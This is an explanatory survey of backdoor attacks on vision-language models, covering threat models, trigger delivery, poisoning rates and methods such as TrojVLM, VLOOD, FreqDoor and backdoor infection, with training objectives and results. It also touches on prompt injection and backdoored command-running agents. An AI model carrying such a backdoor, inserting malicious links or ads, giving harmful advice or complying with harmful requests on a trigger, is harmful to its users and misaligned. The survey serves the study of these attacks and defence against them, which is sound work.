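# Backdoors that make vision-language models output malicious links or harmful instructions

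## How vision-language models work and what a backdoor in one does

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. A user can show it a photograph and ask what is in it, or give it a scanned invoice and ask for the total. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) lists chatbots, medical image analysis, surveillance, computer-use agents, robotics and autonomous driving among the current uses.

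A backdoor in a vision-language model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in the image, a word in the question or an object in the scene. The payload is whatever the model outputs or does when the trigger appears, such as a link to a malicious site. On all other inputs the model answers as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

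### The three parts of a VLM

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It cuts the image into square patches and produces one vector for each. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches p pixels on a side, therefore yields

n = (H/p) × (W/p)

vectors, as *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) puts it. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels with 14-pixel patches gives 32 × 32, or 1,024.

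The language model is the kind of network that runs a text chatbot. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector called an embedding. The encoder's vectors usually differ in length from these embeddings, and the language model hasn't learned to interpret them. The connector, typically a small network, converts them into the language model's format. It often reduces the number of vectors too. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model-building team, merges each two-by-two block of visual vectors into one, which would reduce the 1,024 vectors above to 256.

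What reaches the language model is then a single row of vectors, some from the picture and some from the question. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe the language model as processing the image vectors "exactly as if they were token embeddings", and the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) speaks of "visual words". The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the picture, the question and the answer so far. With I for the image, x for the text prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer:

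p(y | I, x) = p(y₁ | I, x) × p(y₂ | I, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | I, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The connector can be much smaller than the models it joins. Lee and colleagues trained one with 50 million parameters to join a vision encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion that had no native vision, and they left both models unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8%, against 42.3% without the images. When they gave it a photograph of a dog on grass, the vectors for the dog's patches already pointed towards the word "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A simple classifier using only the connector's output could separate object from background almost perfectly, so in that system, at least, much of the recognition happens before the language model processes the image.

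A backdoor can sit on either side of the connector, in the vision encoder or in the language model. Given a photo of a dog, a corrupted vision encoder could pass on vectors that represent a cat, while a corrupted language model could receive the correct vectors and still write something else. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks on two open VLMs and sorts payloads into five types, tested both locations with a backdoor that makes a model refuse to answer. Training only the vision encoder on the altered data produced the refusal on 99.8% of triggered inputs, and training only the language model produced it on 99.6%.

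Some newer models drop the separate encoder. Most sizes of Gemma 4 have one, but the 12-billion-parameter model replaces it with a single matrix multiplication and feeds nearly raw patches to the language model (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), Chen, Ni and colleagues still count encoder-based designs as the norm, but they extrapolate that encoder-free models catch up at around 10²² training operations. That is roughly a thousandth of what recent flagship models use, so the three-part design may not stay typical. Removing the encoder removes one place to hide a backdoor, but an attacker can still plant one through training.

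### Fine-tuning, and why it can plant a backdoor

Developers usually start with an existing vision encoder and language model, and train in stages. Qwen first trained only the connector, with the other two parts frozen, and then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it responds to people.

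Each example is a triple of an image, an instruction and an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, assembled 158,000 of them to build LLaVA, an open VLM whose successors serve as test subjects in much of the backdoor research. One of their pictures shows people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage. The instruction asks what type of vehicle it is, and the answer identifies a black sport utility vehicle. (GPT-4 wrote these answers without ever receiving the photographs. It worked from captions and from the coordinates of the objects in them.)

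For each triple, training computes the probability that the model currently assigns to the supplied answer and nudges the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, so as to raise that probability. Formally it minimises the average of

−log p(y | I, x)

over all the triples. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer. As Shapourian and colleagues explain, developers leave the image vectors out of it because a VLM never has to generate an image.

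This procedure does not check the answer against the picture. If a triple pairs the garage photograph with an answer about a bicycle, the same arithmetic makes "bicycle" more likely. A few random errors do little damage because thousands of correct examples outweigh them. But if the wrong answers all go with some feature that the correct examples lack, the model can fit both groups by treating that feature as a trigger, giving the wrong answer when it is present and the normal answer when it is absent.

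In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, without controlling the training itself. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that the attacker has altered, so a rate of 1% in a set of 20,000 means 200 altered examples.

### The two conditions, and how to measure them

Write f for the backdoored model, y for the normal answer and y* for the answer the attacker wants. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, whether to the image, the text or both. The attacker wants two things to hold:

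f(I, x) ≈ y  (clean input, normal answer)

f(T(I, x)) ≈ y*  (triggered input, attacker's answer)

The first condition matters because a buyer who finds that the model answers badly will discard it. BackdoorVLM combines both conditions into one sum that training minimizes, the error on clean examples plus λ times the error on poisoned ones. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ, the weight on the second condition, and can redefine either error. Someone who can only slip examples into the data has to accept λ = 1 and the standard error measure.

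Researchers measure how well the second condition holds by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Studies detect the payload differently. One may search for an exact string and another for a keyword, so ASRs from different papers may not be comparable. The companion measure is false activation, where the payload appears without the trigger.

An ASR means little without the false activation rate, as the BackdoorVLM results for one LLaVA model at a poisoning rate of about 1% show. With a text trigger and a payload that adds a fixed phrase to the answer, the ASR was 100% and false activation was 0%. The model's score on ordinary visual questions fell only slightly, from 76.7 before fine-tuning to 75.2 after. With an image patch as the trigger and a swapped concept as the payload, the ASR was 17.1%, but the swap also occurred on 11.2% of inputs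 without the patch, so most of the measured success was not due to the trigger.

In a third case, the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the trigger was again a patch, and the ASR was 32.3%. The patch had achieved almost nothing, because the original model already complied with 35.6% of those requests before poisoning. Without that baseline, the attack would look moderately successful.

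### From a wrong label to any text at all

Backdoors in neural networks predate VLMs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced them with examples including a road-sign classifier that labelled a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign.

A backdoor in a classifier can only make it output a wrong label from a fixed list. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, for example, an attacker can only get one of nine wrong digits. Any harm depends on what another system does with that label.

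A VLM does not choose its answer from a fixed list of labels. The Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so an answer just ten tokens long can take about 10⁵⁴ forms, and the attacker can choose any of them. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) compares the two cases using y* for the attacker's target output, which is a label in a classifier but a sequence of words containing the attacker's text in a VLM. That text can be the entire answer or appear anywhere inside an otherwise normal one. Inserted text is a problem for defenders because the rest of the answer may be correct.

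If a photograph of a dog on a lawn contains a trigger, a clean model will still say that a dog is lying on the grass, but a backdoored model might say that it's a cat. Anyone looking at the photograph will notice the error, but a program that files pictures by their captions will misfile it.

With a different payload, the model describes the dog correctly and adds a link, supposedly to a page about dog care. The accurate description gives the user some reason to trust the link as well.

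Or suppose the owner asks which treats are safe, and the model recommends chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. The advice has the same tone as good advice, so only an owner who already knows that chocolate is poisonous to dogs would notice the error.

In the last version, the VLM steers a delivery robot and nobody reads its output. The dog is standing in the robot's path, and the model writes "continue" when it should write "stop". Tran and Nguyen illustrate a similar failure in cars, though they didn't measure it. The model is asked for the closest object so that the car can avoid a collision, and it names the second closest.

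These four attacks differ only in y* in the formula, but some are harder to plant than others. In the LLaVA model, the text triggers that added a phrase every time swapped a concept in only 53% to 73% of cases.

### Attacks that leave the model unmodified

Two other kinds of attack can put the same malicious link in front of a user. An adversarial image has pixels that an attacker has adjusted, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a normal model gives a wrong or chosen output. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page, an email or lettering inside a picture, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Both attacks take place while the model is in use, and the attacker does not alter its weights. Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial inputs from backdoors early on, describing adversarial inputs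 as "bugs in non-malicious models".

Users may be unable to tell a backdoor from an attack that alters only the input image. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) made imperceptible changes to photographs given to unmodified open VLMs. The models could then chat normally for more than 25 turns and, once the user asked about stocks or an election, recommend the stock or party the attacker had chosen. This looks just like a backdoor triggered by a topic, but the attacker controlled neither the training nor the data, and the attack affects only users who upload an altered photograph.

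A backdoor, by contrast, is part of the model, so every copy contains it, any input that carries the trigger activates it, and deleting a suspicious image does not remove it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial inputs, because neural networks are meant, in part, to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs specially. An adversarial image exploits a mistake that better training might correct, whereas a backdoored network has correctly learned a rule that an attacker chose.

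Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Some use "test-time backdoor" for a pixel pattern that steers an unmodified model, an attack that BackdoorVLM places closer to adversarial attacks. If a trusted copy of the same model exists, running the same input through both copies is a rough way to tell whether the attack is in the input or the weights. If both output the link, the attack is in the input, but if only the suspect copy does, the attack may be in its weights. This check can be wrong because an adversarial image computed against one version of a model may fail on another.

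## Who can plant the backdoor and who supplies the trigger

A backdoor does harm only if someone plants it and someone, possibly a different person, later shows the trigger to the trained model. An attacker who plants a backdoor often can't give the model any input after training, so a description of an attack should cover both what the attacker controls during training and how the trigger gets into the input.

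### What the attacker controls

The attacker with the least control only publishes data. In *CBV* (2026), the attacker builds a poisoned dataset and puts it in a public repository, without knowing which model someone will train on it or how. The altered images have to look natural because a developer may inspect them before training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe two other ways an attacker could plant a backdoor. One is to post poisoned text on the public web, where developers get much of their pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from. The other is to infiltrate an outside contractor that supplies developers with fine-tuning data. The researchers think the web route looks practical, while the contractor route has been studied much less.

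An attacker with training control runs the whole training process. Tran and Nguyen assume a malicious provider who knows everything about the model and releases it for others to use. Such a provider can expect customers because fine-tuning a large VLM can take hundreds to thousands of hours of processor time, and many organisations rely on public checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) or on a cloud service that fine-tunes models for them. The provider does not have the private data on which a customer will later train or use the model.

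That gap is a small obstacle. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called VLOOD that deliberately uses just 3,000 unrelated image-text pairs from other sources. Tran and Nguyen measured an attack success rate of 93.2% when they tested VLOOD with no defence in place.

*BackdoorVLM* lists ten published attacks on VLMs and sorts them by this distinction. Six need only data poisoning and four need training control. In all ten the backdoor ends up in the model's weights. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Ads*, divide attackers differently, by how deep into a deployed system they can reach, and they include attackers who never touch the weights. Their payload is an advertisement that the model adds to a correct answer when, for example, a user shows it food and asks for a recommendation. They define three tiers of access:

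- The system prompt is a block of text that an application's developer places ahead of each user's message, usually out of the user's sight. An attacker at this tier writes the hidden rule in plain language. Yao and colleagues give the GPT Store and Amazon Bedrock as examples of platforms where developers build assistants this way.
- A learned prompt (or "soft prompt") is a short list of vectors that a system inserts ahead of the input. Training adjusts these vectors while the model's weights stay frozen. Their example is the prompt-tuning service of Google's Vertex AI, though an attacker could also break into the servers that run a model.
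- With access to the weights, the attacker fine-tunes a public model and uploads the result to a sharing site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. The developers who download it will write their own system prompts, so the backdoor has to work under instructions that the attacker can't predict.

The platforms are examples from March 2026, and what each lets a developer change may differ now. More access made the attack work better. The system prompt alone worked well on only one of the three models tested, while learned prompts and fine-tuning worked on all three.

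### Does a malicious system prompt count as a backdoor?

To the user, an assistant with a hidden rule in its prompt looks exactly like one with a backdoor. It answers normally until a hidden condition holds, and then an advertisement appears. The user can't see the rule or tell whether it is in the prompt or the weights.

A malicious system prompt does not change the model. Other applications that use the same model are unaffected, and deleting the malicious text ends the attack. The person who wrote that text also runs the application, and could have added the same advertisement with a few lines of ordinary code. BackdoorVLM has no tier for system prompts. If a backdoor is behaviour planted in a model, an application with a malicious system prompt is better described as dishonest than as backdoored. The attack still matters to anyone who uses an assistant built by a stranger, and checking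 the model's weights would not reveal it.

Learned prompts are harder to classify. They too leave the base model unchanged, and removing the prompt vectors removes the behaviour. However, the attacker trains these vectors on poisoned data, and people can't read them as text. A developer who downloads someone else's learned prompt is in much the same position as one who downloads a model, so it seems right to count this as a backdoor in the adapted model.

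### Who presents the trigger

The researcher adds the trigger to the input in an experiment, but somebody else has to add it in a real deployment. When the trigger is a secret pixel patch, it's often hard to say who that would be.

Suppose an attacker trains a VLM to add a link whenever a certain patch appears in the image, and uploads the model to a sharing site. The developer of a recipe app downloads it, and over the next year users send it a million photographs of their dinners. The number of links they receive is

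N × q × ASR

where N is the number of inputs and q is the share that contain the trigger. No one outside the attacker's circle knows the patch and it doesn't occur in photographs of food, so q is practically zero. Even an ASR of 100% then produces nothing. If the trigger is instead a sort of picture that 5% of users send anyway, an ASR of only 60% produces 30,000 links.

Yao and colleagues raise this objection against most earlier backdoors in VLMs, which rely on patches or special words. They add that an artificial pattern is an anomaly that an input filter could detect.

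A patch suits an attacker who can supply or alter images that the model will process. Someone who wants harmful instructions from a company's deployed model can add the patch to an image they upload. Another attacker might put it in a product photograph that a shopping assistant will process, or in an image on a page that a web-browsing agent will visit. In these cases the attacker supplies the trigger, and the model's other users never encounter it.

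The trigger can also be a physical object, such as the sticker on the stop sign in Gu and colleagues' early experiment. Tran and Nguyen list a later attack on driving models, BadVLMDriver, that also uses a physical object. The attacker could place such an object by the road. If the object is a common one, a pedestrian carrying it supplies the trigger without knowing.

Tran and Nguyen's own attack falls in between. Their trigger resembles the faint noise that a camera produces in poor light, so they argue that ordinary conditions could set it off. If so, the attacker gives up control over when the payload appears, and a developer who tests the model on enough dim photographs might come across it.

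The same trade-off applies to any trigger that users supply themselves. The attacker doesn't have to alter any inputs, but can't choose the victims or the timing, and anyone who meets the condition might notice the backdoor. A secret patch is much harder to discover by accident, but also much harder to deliver. Which kind of trigger is more dangerous depends on the attacker's aim. An advertiser wants as many activations as possible, while someone attacking one company may need only a single activation.

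Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested two backdoor triggers in text-only agents that run commands on a computer. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary type of file path that a user's own request might contain. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model produced the attacker's chosen command on 92.7% of prompts containing the file path, but on only 10.5% of those containing the rare string.

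Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. They justify this by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. In these agents, at least, the trigger that was easier to supply also worked better.

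### Planting through text and activating through an image

In BackdoorVLM, text triggers were much easier to plant than small image patches, but a text trigger works only if someone puts the right words in the prompt. An altered image is easier to get past a person, who may notice an odd phrase but not a slight change in some pixels.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, propose a way to combine the two, called backdoor infection. The backdoor is planted through text, and an attacker later activates it with an image, although the model was never trained to respond to an image trigger.

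This is possible because the picture's vectors, v₁ … vₙ, and the embeddings of the question's words, e₁ … eₘ, enter the language model in one row:

(v₁, …, vₙ, e₁, …, eₘ)

Suppose a text backdoor responds to a certain word. The model represents that word as an embedding, τ, and typing the word places τ among the e's. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the payload also appears when τ is among the v's, because most VLMs process every vector in the row the same way, wherever it came from. If so, an attacker could trigger the backdoor with an image that the vision encoder and connector turn into something close to τ, even if the question is innocent.

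The attack assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and knows both the original text trigger and what it does. The attacker can't change the model, but doesn't need to have planted the backdoor. This suggests that the likely targets are openly downloadable models, or closed models attacked by an insider at the company that runs them.

To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 open VLMs, using four payloads and four text triggers. They then put the trigger's vector into a tenth of the image's positions, apparently without making a picture that would produce it. One payload made the model refuse to answer. With a black image and one of the triggers, refusals rose from 5% to 100% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and from 2% to 97.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, they rose only from 3.5% to 4%.

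Llama 3.2, by comparison, keeps image vectors out of the shared row and passes them to its language model through separate cross-attention layers. The text trigger still caused refusals on 98% of inputs that came with a black image, so the backdoor was present. Placing the trigger's vector on the image side had no effect, with a refusal rate of 10% before and 9.5% after. The hypothesis predicts this result, but it comes from only one model.

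Wang and colleagues also report that infection improved attack success by "up to 330%" on Gemma 3. This can't be a success rate, since those stop at 100%. Their main score is a ratio. Where the image raises the ASR, they divide that rise by the rise that the text trigger causes:

R = (ASR with image trigger − ASR with no trigger) / (ASR with text trigger − ASR with no trigger)

A score of 1 means that the image works as well as the text trigger. The score can exceed 1 simply because the payload already appears on most inputs without a trigger, which leaves the text trigger little to add. In one test on an InternVL3 model, the payload appeared on 91.5% of inputs with no trigger, 99% with the text trigger and 100% with the infected image, giving a score R of about 1.13. Most of the scores were positive, which supports the basic claim, but the large ones need checking against the underlying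 rates.

Making real images that activate the backdoor was less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried this with 100 photographs for each of eight backdoored models. They succeeded on all 100 for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, 83 for one of the InternVL3 models, and only 4 for two of the others. For three models, they found no working image.

An attacker with the weights can compute adversarial images even against a clean model, as Schlarmann and Hein did. With a backdoored model, knowing the text trigger reduced the computation needed to find such images in most of the cases where the search succeeded. More importantly, a company that learns of a text trigger and blocks the word hasn't disabled the backdoor, because images may still produce the same behaviour.

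### How much poisoned data it takes

How much of a VLM's training data an attacker must poison depends heavily on the trigger. In BackdoorVLM's tests on LLaVA, with about 1% of the data poisoned (roughly 200 examples), text triggers made the model refuse to answer every time, but a small image patch never did. At 5%, the same kind of patch caused refusals on 99.3% of triggered inputs.

Hidden Ads needed less poisoned data. With 25 poisoned examples in a training set of about 2,500 (1%), the model added the advertisement on 61% of the inputs that should trigger it and on none of the others. The 61% rose to 86% with 100 examples and 97% with 756. Hidden Ads may have needed less because a VLM can already recognise food, whereas it has to learn an arbitrary patch from scratch. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different models and training.

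In those tests the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate rose together, so it is unclear which of them matters. Two of Yao and colleagues' runs help to separate them. About 190 poisoned examples mixed with 600 clean ones gave a success rate of 94%, and 200 mixed with 2,400 clean ones gave 88%, so four times as much clean data lowered the success rate only modestly.

Souly and colleagues tested the same question on a far larger scale, in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 text models, rather than VLMs, from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. The backdoor made a model output gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it, but 100 were not.

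The larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Larger models would be harder to poison if an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, but they are easier to poison if the number of documents is fixed, because a bigger collection offers more places to insert them. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

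In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it's unclear whether the number stays constant for even larger models or more complex payloads. The company also argues that getting any particular page into the training set is harder for an attacker than producing the required number of documents, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer.

Hu and colleagues' agents give a rough idea of how much poisoned data a more complex payload needs. The 92.7% result took about 100 million poisoned tokens. At around 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that reliably produced gibberish, the attack still worked on some prompts. Their larger models were also more vulnerable. With about 100 million poisoned tokens, success rose from 13.1% in a model with 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

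All this suggests that clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can even strengthen one. They told a text model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, always for a user with the same name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists written for other users added to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when that name appeared, and not otherwise.

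The proposed explanation is that clean examples of the number task without the name teach the model to link the behaviour to the name. If every training example contained both the task and the name, nothing in the data would show that the name mattered. The same thing happened in a small image classifier for handwritten digits, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits raised the success rate of a patch trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%. The effect still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data unrelated to the task doesn't produce it.

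Clean data may have a different effect when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is mixed in. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean examples in with the poisoned ones, where the clean examples could serve as a comparison.

It isn't certain that this matters for VLMs. In the German experiment the payload never appeared in the training examples, whereas most attacks on VLMs write it into the answers, which gives training a much more direct signal. But it does weaken the obvious precaution of fine-tuning a test model on a purchased batch of data alone and looking for strange behaviour. The test could find nothing, and the backdoor could then form once the batch is combined with the rest of the training data.

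### Which combinations make sense

An attacker's access limits which triggers and payloads are worth planting. The table pairs each type of attacker with a trigger that someone could realistically supply.

| Attacker | Access | Who supplies the trigger | Plausible payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a poisoned dataset | Some of the fine-tuning data | A user whose photograph shows an ordinary trigger concept | A false description or an advertisement |
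| Author of web pages | A tiny part of the pretraining data | The victim's own request, or a page that the attacker writes | Gibberish, or a harmful command from an agent |
| Model provider or fine-tuning service | The whole training run | A user with an ordinary picture and question | A link or advertisement after a correct answer |
| Provider of a model for cars or robots | The whole training run | Anyone who brings the chosen object into the camera's view | A wrong decision about movement |
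| Supplier who later uses the deployed model | Training data or the whole training run | The attacker, with a secret phrase or patch | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Supplier of a learned prompt | Vectors ahead of the input, with the weights frozen | A user with an ordinary picture and question | An advertisement |
| Application developer | The system prompt only, so the model itself has no backdoor | A user with an ordinary picture and question | A link or advertisement |
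| Someone who exploits an existing text backdoor | A copy of the weights, and knowledge of the text trigger | The attacker, with an altered image | Whatever the original backdoor does |

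## How a trigger is tied to a fixed sentence or a link

To make a model add a fixed sentence or link, an attacker puts a trigger in the image or question of a training example and adds the payload to the answer. For example, if a clean example pairs a photograph with the answer "a dog lying on the grass", the attacker adds a small patch to the photograph and a web address to the answer. Training on such examples teaches the model to output the address when an image contains the patch.

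### The training objective

Written out in full, the combined objective introduced earlier is

Σ −log p(y | I, x) + λ Σ −log p(y* | T(I, x))

The first sum runs over clean examples and the second over triggered ones. Here y* is the whole altered answer, description included, so much of the second sum only repeats what the model already does well. The new part is the payload, and its probability splits in two:

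p(payload) = p(first token) × p(remaining tokens | first token)

The probability that the model outputs the payload (the fixed sentence or link) is the probability of the payload's first token times the probability of the remaining tokens given the first. Both also depend on the image, the question and the answer so far. The second probability is easy to raise, because the payload is the same in every poisoned example and each of its tokens predicts the next. Learning the first token is harder, because it has to become likely when the trigger is present and stay unlikely when it is absent.

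When the weight λ is 1, a poisoning rate of 1% gives the triggered examples roughly 1% of the influence on training. Only an attacker who controls training can raise λ, which has much the same effect as adding copies of those examples. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with 1% of the data poisoned and an ordinary object as the trigger. Raising λ in three steps took the ASR from 0% to 33%, 67% and 100%. These figures are all multiples of a third, so there may have been very few test images. Captions of clean images were no worse at the highest λ than at the lowest.

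### TrojVLM: keeping the rest of the answer faithful

A link is more convincing after a correct description than after nonsense. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) inserts the payload at random positions in the training answers, which breaks up normal word sequences. With the ordinary training objective, this sometimes damaged the descriptions, and some captions repeated the payload or contained phrases such as "eating a spoon".

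The ordinary error looks only at the probability of the exact correct token. If that token is "dog", it makes no difference whether the rest of the probability goes to "puppy" or to "spoon". TrojVLM adds a second term, the semantic preservation loss, which compares embeddings:

L = L_LM − average of cos(êᵢ, eᵢ)

L_LM is the ordinary error on clean and triggered examples, eᵢ is the embedding of the correct token at position i, and êᵢ is the embedding the model predicts there. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Since words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, predicting "puppy" now adds less to the loss than predicting "spoon".

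The extra term had a modest measured benefit. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu's 2025 dissertation, compares training with and without it on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. The dissertation removes the payload from each caption, then scores the rest with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The extra term raised CIDEr on triggered images by 2.3 to 5.9 points, depending on the payload. With a web address as the payload, CIDEr rose from 113.3 to 115.6 and the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.4% to 98.8%. The original clean model scored 113.5 on clean images, so training without the extra term had lowered caption quality only slightly on average, even if some captions were absurd.

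TrojVLM trains only the connector of BLIP-2, an open VLM, and leaves the vision encoder and language model unchanged. A connector can therefore hold a backdoor too. The altered connector feeds the language model different vectors, which cause it to write the payload. Comparing only the language model's weights with a trusted copy would show no difference.

TrojVLM never inserted its payload on clean inputs in the two visual question-answering tests where the dissertation reports its false activation rate. In one of these tests, an older poisoning method that Lyu adapted for comparison inserted its payload on 97.4% of triggered inputs, but also on 96.8% of clean ones. The first users of such a model would notice the payload.

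### Where the backdoored model looks

The dissertation also examines how the patch leads to the text, using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that most influence a network's output. In the vision encoder of a backdoored model, the highlighted regions included both the patch and the objects the question was about. Without the patch, the highlighted regions looked much like a clean model's.

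BLIP-2's connector turns each image into 32 vectors. For a photograph of plates of eggs, three of the vectors each concentrated on the plates, while another covered a broad area that included the trigger patch. This suggests that the trigger passes through the connector without displacing the ordinary content, which would explain why the description stays correct. But the maps of where the vectors concentrate cover only a few examples, and a highlighted region does not prove that the model used it.

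A second experiment gives better evidence. Lyu kept only the 1% of image vectors that contained the patch and set the rest to zero. The model still wrote the payload, followed by a description of a man in a white shirt and black trousers. When Lyu set every vector to zero, the model wrote only the description of the man. That description was evidently what the model produced when it had no picture to describe, and the patch alone was enough to produce the payload.

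### VLOOD: working without the original training data

TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has the model's fine-tuning data. VLOOD, presented by Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead uses just 3,000 unrelated image-text pairs and trains on both a clean and a triggered version of each.

With the ordinary objective, this small set produced a poor backdoor. The payload appeared on 99.9% of triggered images but also on 62.7% of clean ones. VLOOD makes three changes:

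- On clean examples, a distillation term penalises the backdoored model when its output probabilities differ from those of the original. The attacker has the original model, so it can stand in for the missing data.
- On triggered examples, an embedding term keeps the predicted words close in meaning to the correct ones, much as in TrojVLM.
- A weight λ shifts during training towards whichever half of the task is going worse.

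The full objective is

L = (1 − λ)(L_clean + L_distil) + λ(L_trig + L_embed)

where L_clean and L_trig are the ordinary errors on clean and triggered examples. Lyu and colleagues added each change separately to see what it did:

| Objective | ASR | False activation | CIDEr on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 62.7% | 111.9 |
| With distillation only | 0% | 0% | 114.0 |
| With the embedding term only | 99.9% | 85.2% | 107.6 |
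| With the shifting weight only | 99.9% | 0% | 104.0 |
| All three (VLOOD) | 99.9% | 0% | 115.0 |

Distillation alone erased the backdoor along with the damage. The shifting weight alone confined the payload to triggered images but made ordinary captions somewhat worse, and the other two terms restored the captions' quality. The attack therefore depended mostly on the balance between the two halves of the objective, which a data poisoner can't adjust.

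VLOOD did less well at answering questions. The model's score on clean images fell from 66.1 to 60.9 on one standard test and from 45.0 to 39.4 on another, a drop that a buyer who knew the original scores could notice. The captioning tests were also fairly easy for the attack, since the researchers trained on one set of everyday photographs and tested on another. A customer's X-rays or invoices would differ much more from the attacker's data.

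### FreqDoor: spreading the trigger across the image

Both attacks use a patch that a person could spot. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) instead uses a faint change spread over the whole picture. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. FreqDoor alters the strength of some waves but keeps their positions, which carry most of the visible structure. Like TrojVLM, it trains only the connector and combines the ordinary error with a cosine term.

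The attack success rate on Flickr8k was 98.4% to 99.8% across three vision-language models. On COCO, a larger and more varied set of photographs, it was 89.3% for BLIP-2, 83.6% for InstructBLIP and 54.5% for a LLaVA model, even though 40% of the training pairs were poisoned. The trigger was also easy to damage. On Flickr8k, JPEG compression cut the success rate for BLIP-2 from 99.6% to 64.0%, and blurring cut it for LLaVA from 98.4% to 8.5%. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, which could damage the trigger before the model receives the image.

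### What a data poisoner can achieve

In the attacks above, the attacker runs the training. *BackdoorVLM* mainly tests data poisoning instead. Its five payload classes are:

- Targeted refusal: the model declines to answer.
- Malicious injection: the model answers normally and then adds a fixed phrase.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests.
- Concept substitution: the model calls one thing by the name of another.
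- Perceptual hijack: the model answers as if it had received a different picture, chosen by the attacker.

The benchmark includes twelve attacks, of which three use text triggers, five use image triggers and four combine the two. The researchers ran them on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, and poisoned about 1% of the data.

Nine of the twelve attacks can produce malicious injection, the class relevant to links. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer ended with the exact phrase.

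| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Text (three attacks) | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Small image patch | 0% | 0% |
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 0% | 0% |
| Second picture blended into the image | 93.5% | 29.9% |
| Text and image together (three attacks) | 99.1% to 99.9% | 99.9% to 100% |

There were no false activations in any test. At this poisoning rate, a text trigger is almost certain to work, a small patch fails, and whether a blended picture works depends heavily on the model.

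The researchers suggest that the blended picture works better than the patch because it covers a large area. Their Grad-CAM maps for two photographs, made with refusal backdoors, are consistent with this. The patch produced one sharp spot, while the blended picture produced a diffuse pattern, so the model may need only part of it. This doesn't explain why the blended picture worked so much less well on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5, and the two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

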